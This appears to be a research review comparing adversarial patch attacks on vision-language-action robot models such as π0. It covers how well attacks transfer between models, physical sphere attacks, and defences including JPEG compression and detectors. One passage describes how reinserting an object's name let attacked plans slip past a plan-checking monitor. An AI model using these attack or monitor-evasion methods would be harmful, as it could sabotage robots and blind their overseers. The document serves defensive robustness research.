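One of the three UADA patches caused nearly all of the failures behind the attack's 34.7% average on π0.5 in Spatial. The model never failed there without a patch, so each seed's rate is the number of failures in 100 rollouts, and the three numbers add up to 104. The paper divides by the number of seeds when it calculates standard deviation, so the reported spread of 46.2 points is possible only if one patch caused 100 failures and the other two caused four between them.

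The adapted UADA therefore broke π0.5 completely in one run and hardly at all in the others. The same calculation puts the best runs on Goal, Object and Long at about 66%, 100% and 88%. If one patch was the best on all four suites, its average was about 88%, not far below DRIFT's 99.3%. If a third of runs succeed, ten runs have a 98% chance of producing at least one working patch, but three runs are far too few to estimate that share well.

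Restarts would not have closed the gap on π0. With three runs, the best can be at most 1.41 standard deviations above the average, so UADA's best run on Spatial reached at most 34%. Longer optimisation might have helped, but nobody has tested this.

DRIFT's loss is also similar to the adapted UADA's. The re-run of UADA maximised the squared change in the final action after all ten steps. If the model took one full-sized step instead, the action would be ε + v(ε, o). With the same starting noise, the patch would change that action by v(ε, o⁺) − v(ε, o), and the square of this change is exactly DRIFT's loss. The two attacks differ in how many steps the gradient has to pass through, so DRIFT's advantage may come mainly from a loss that is easier to optimise. Running UADA through one, two, five and ten steps would test this.

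### Other models and real objects

Tae and Lee found that DRIFT's patches barely transferred between models. A 64-pixel patch made for π0 had a success rate of 8.9% on π0.5, only slightly above the 6.5% for random pixels. A patch of the same size made for π0.5 had a success rate of 24.7% on π0, but they report no random patch of that size on π0 for comparison. They concluded that an effective attack needs the gradients of the model it targets.

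Three months later, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) adapted DRIFT itself as a baseline in *One Patch, Many Policies*, and it transferred much better. They optimised patches on FastWAM, a newer kind of robot model that also learns to predict how a scene will change, and tested them on other models, including π0. DRIFT's patch lowered π0's success rate from 93.0% to 34.75%, while a random patch lowered it to 76.25%. The paper's own attack, which disturbs the network's internal values just before it outputs an action, lowered it to about 25%.

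The conditions were very different from those in the DRIFT paper. Each patch was a 25 cm square, visible to both cameras, under an object the robot had to handle. Liu and colleagues gave all attacks the same training pictures, patch size and placement. Placement mattered a lot. When they moved one of their patches from under the object to the lower right of the table, π0 succeeded in 77.0% of rollouts, about as often as with random pixels under the object.

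Their results are stronger evidence that DRIFT can transfer than that the new attack beats it everywhere. On OpenVLA-OFT, the robot succeeded in 55.25% of rollouts with DRIFT's patch and in 49.25% and 50.0% with the two versions of the new attack. The results table doesn't include the spread over repeated optimisation runs, which can be large, as UADA's results on π0.5 show.

DRIFT's original test was also entirely digital. Tae and Lee pasted the patch into the same place in every wrist picture, with exact colours and no blur. A sticker on a real gripper would also stay in roughly the same place, but lighting and printing would change how it looks, and an object in the gripper might cover it. The JPEG tests described below suggest that the pattern is delicate.

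In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that physical objects can disrupt π0. They used a different simulator, with two-armed robots, to optimise the texture of a sphere with a radius of 3 cm. They considered the gradients of such models inaccessible, so they estimated them from runs with slightly different textures. In simulation, the sphere reduced the average success of π0 and a second model by 31% to 40%, and it also worked on a real two-armed robot. These reductions are relative to runs without a sphere, so they include any harm that a plain sphere would do. Tae and Lee computed π0's gradients on a single consumer graphics card, so estimating them was a choice and not a requirement of the model.

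### Defences and refitted attacks

The same problem arises when researchers test a defence with an attack made for the undefended model. Tae and Lee compressed the images as JPEG files before π0 processed them, which removes fine detail. At a quality setting of 50, DRIFT's success rate fell to 2%. When they optimised the attack with the compression included, its success rate recovered to 28.7%. The defence still helped, but less than the first test suggested.

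Trinh and colleagues found a larger reversal with a monitor that compares DeepThinkVLA's written plan with the instruction. They measured the probability that the monitor rates a random attacked plan as more suspicious than a random normal one, which would be 0.5 for a monitor that guesses. The probability was 0.996 when the attacker replaced the object's name in the plan. It fell to 0.493 when the attacker also put the correct name back elsewhere in the text, although the robot's task performance dropped just as much.

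Other defences have held up better. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) reuses weight changes learned while defending a model on other tasks. It tests two ways of combining them by optimising EDPA separately against each defended model for the full 50,000 updates. On Goal, the robot succeeded in 61.4% of rollouts with plain averaging and 81.2% when the average was scaled back up to the size of the original changes. On Long, the rates were 28.6% and 46.6%. This compares the two defences fairly under EDPA, but an attack with a different loss might do more harm to both.

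*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* tests its detector against an attacker who knows how the detector works and adds a penalty for being detected to the loss. The detector still catches the patch when the penalty is small, and a penalty large enough to evade detection leaves the patch little more harmful than random noise. These results support the defence, though Tramèr and colleagues' experience suggests also trying attacks that use a different approach.

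### What a fair baseline requires

Before testing an adapted attack on a new model, researchers should check that it reproduces its published result on the original model. If a new implementation of UADA can't break OpenVLA, its failure on π0 isn't evidence that π0 is robust.

To compare losses, both attacks need access to the whole network. Comparing an attack that uses only the encoders with DRIFT can instead show how much the extra access helps. Patch size, position and cameras also have to match, as they do for a noise control. Because success can jump from almost nothing to almost 100% over a narrow range of patch sizes, testing several sizes is better than testing one.

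Five hundred updates were clearly enough for DRIFT, but UADA and EDPA might have needed many more, so giving each attack the same number does not guarantee equal effort. Each attack should run until its loss stops improving, with the same number of restarts and the same number of attempts to tune its step size and other settings. Ten or more restarts are preferable when results vary as much as UADA's. The experimenter should report both the average over all restarts and the best patch's result on new rollouts.

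The objective must also suit the new model, and the loss curve can help show whether it does. If the loss barely improves, the optimisation has failed, and a shorter gradient path or a different starting patch may fix it. If the loss improves a lot but the robot still completes its tasks, the objective is probably measuring something that doesn't affect whether the robot succeeds. Only the second result is evidence against the baseline's objective, and neither shows that the model is robust.
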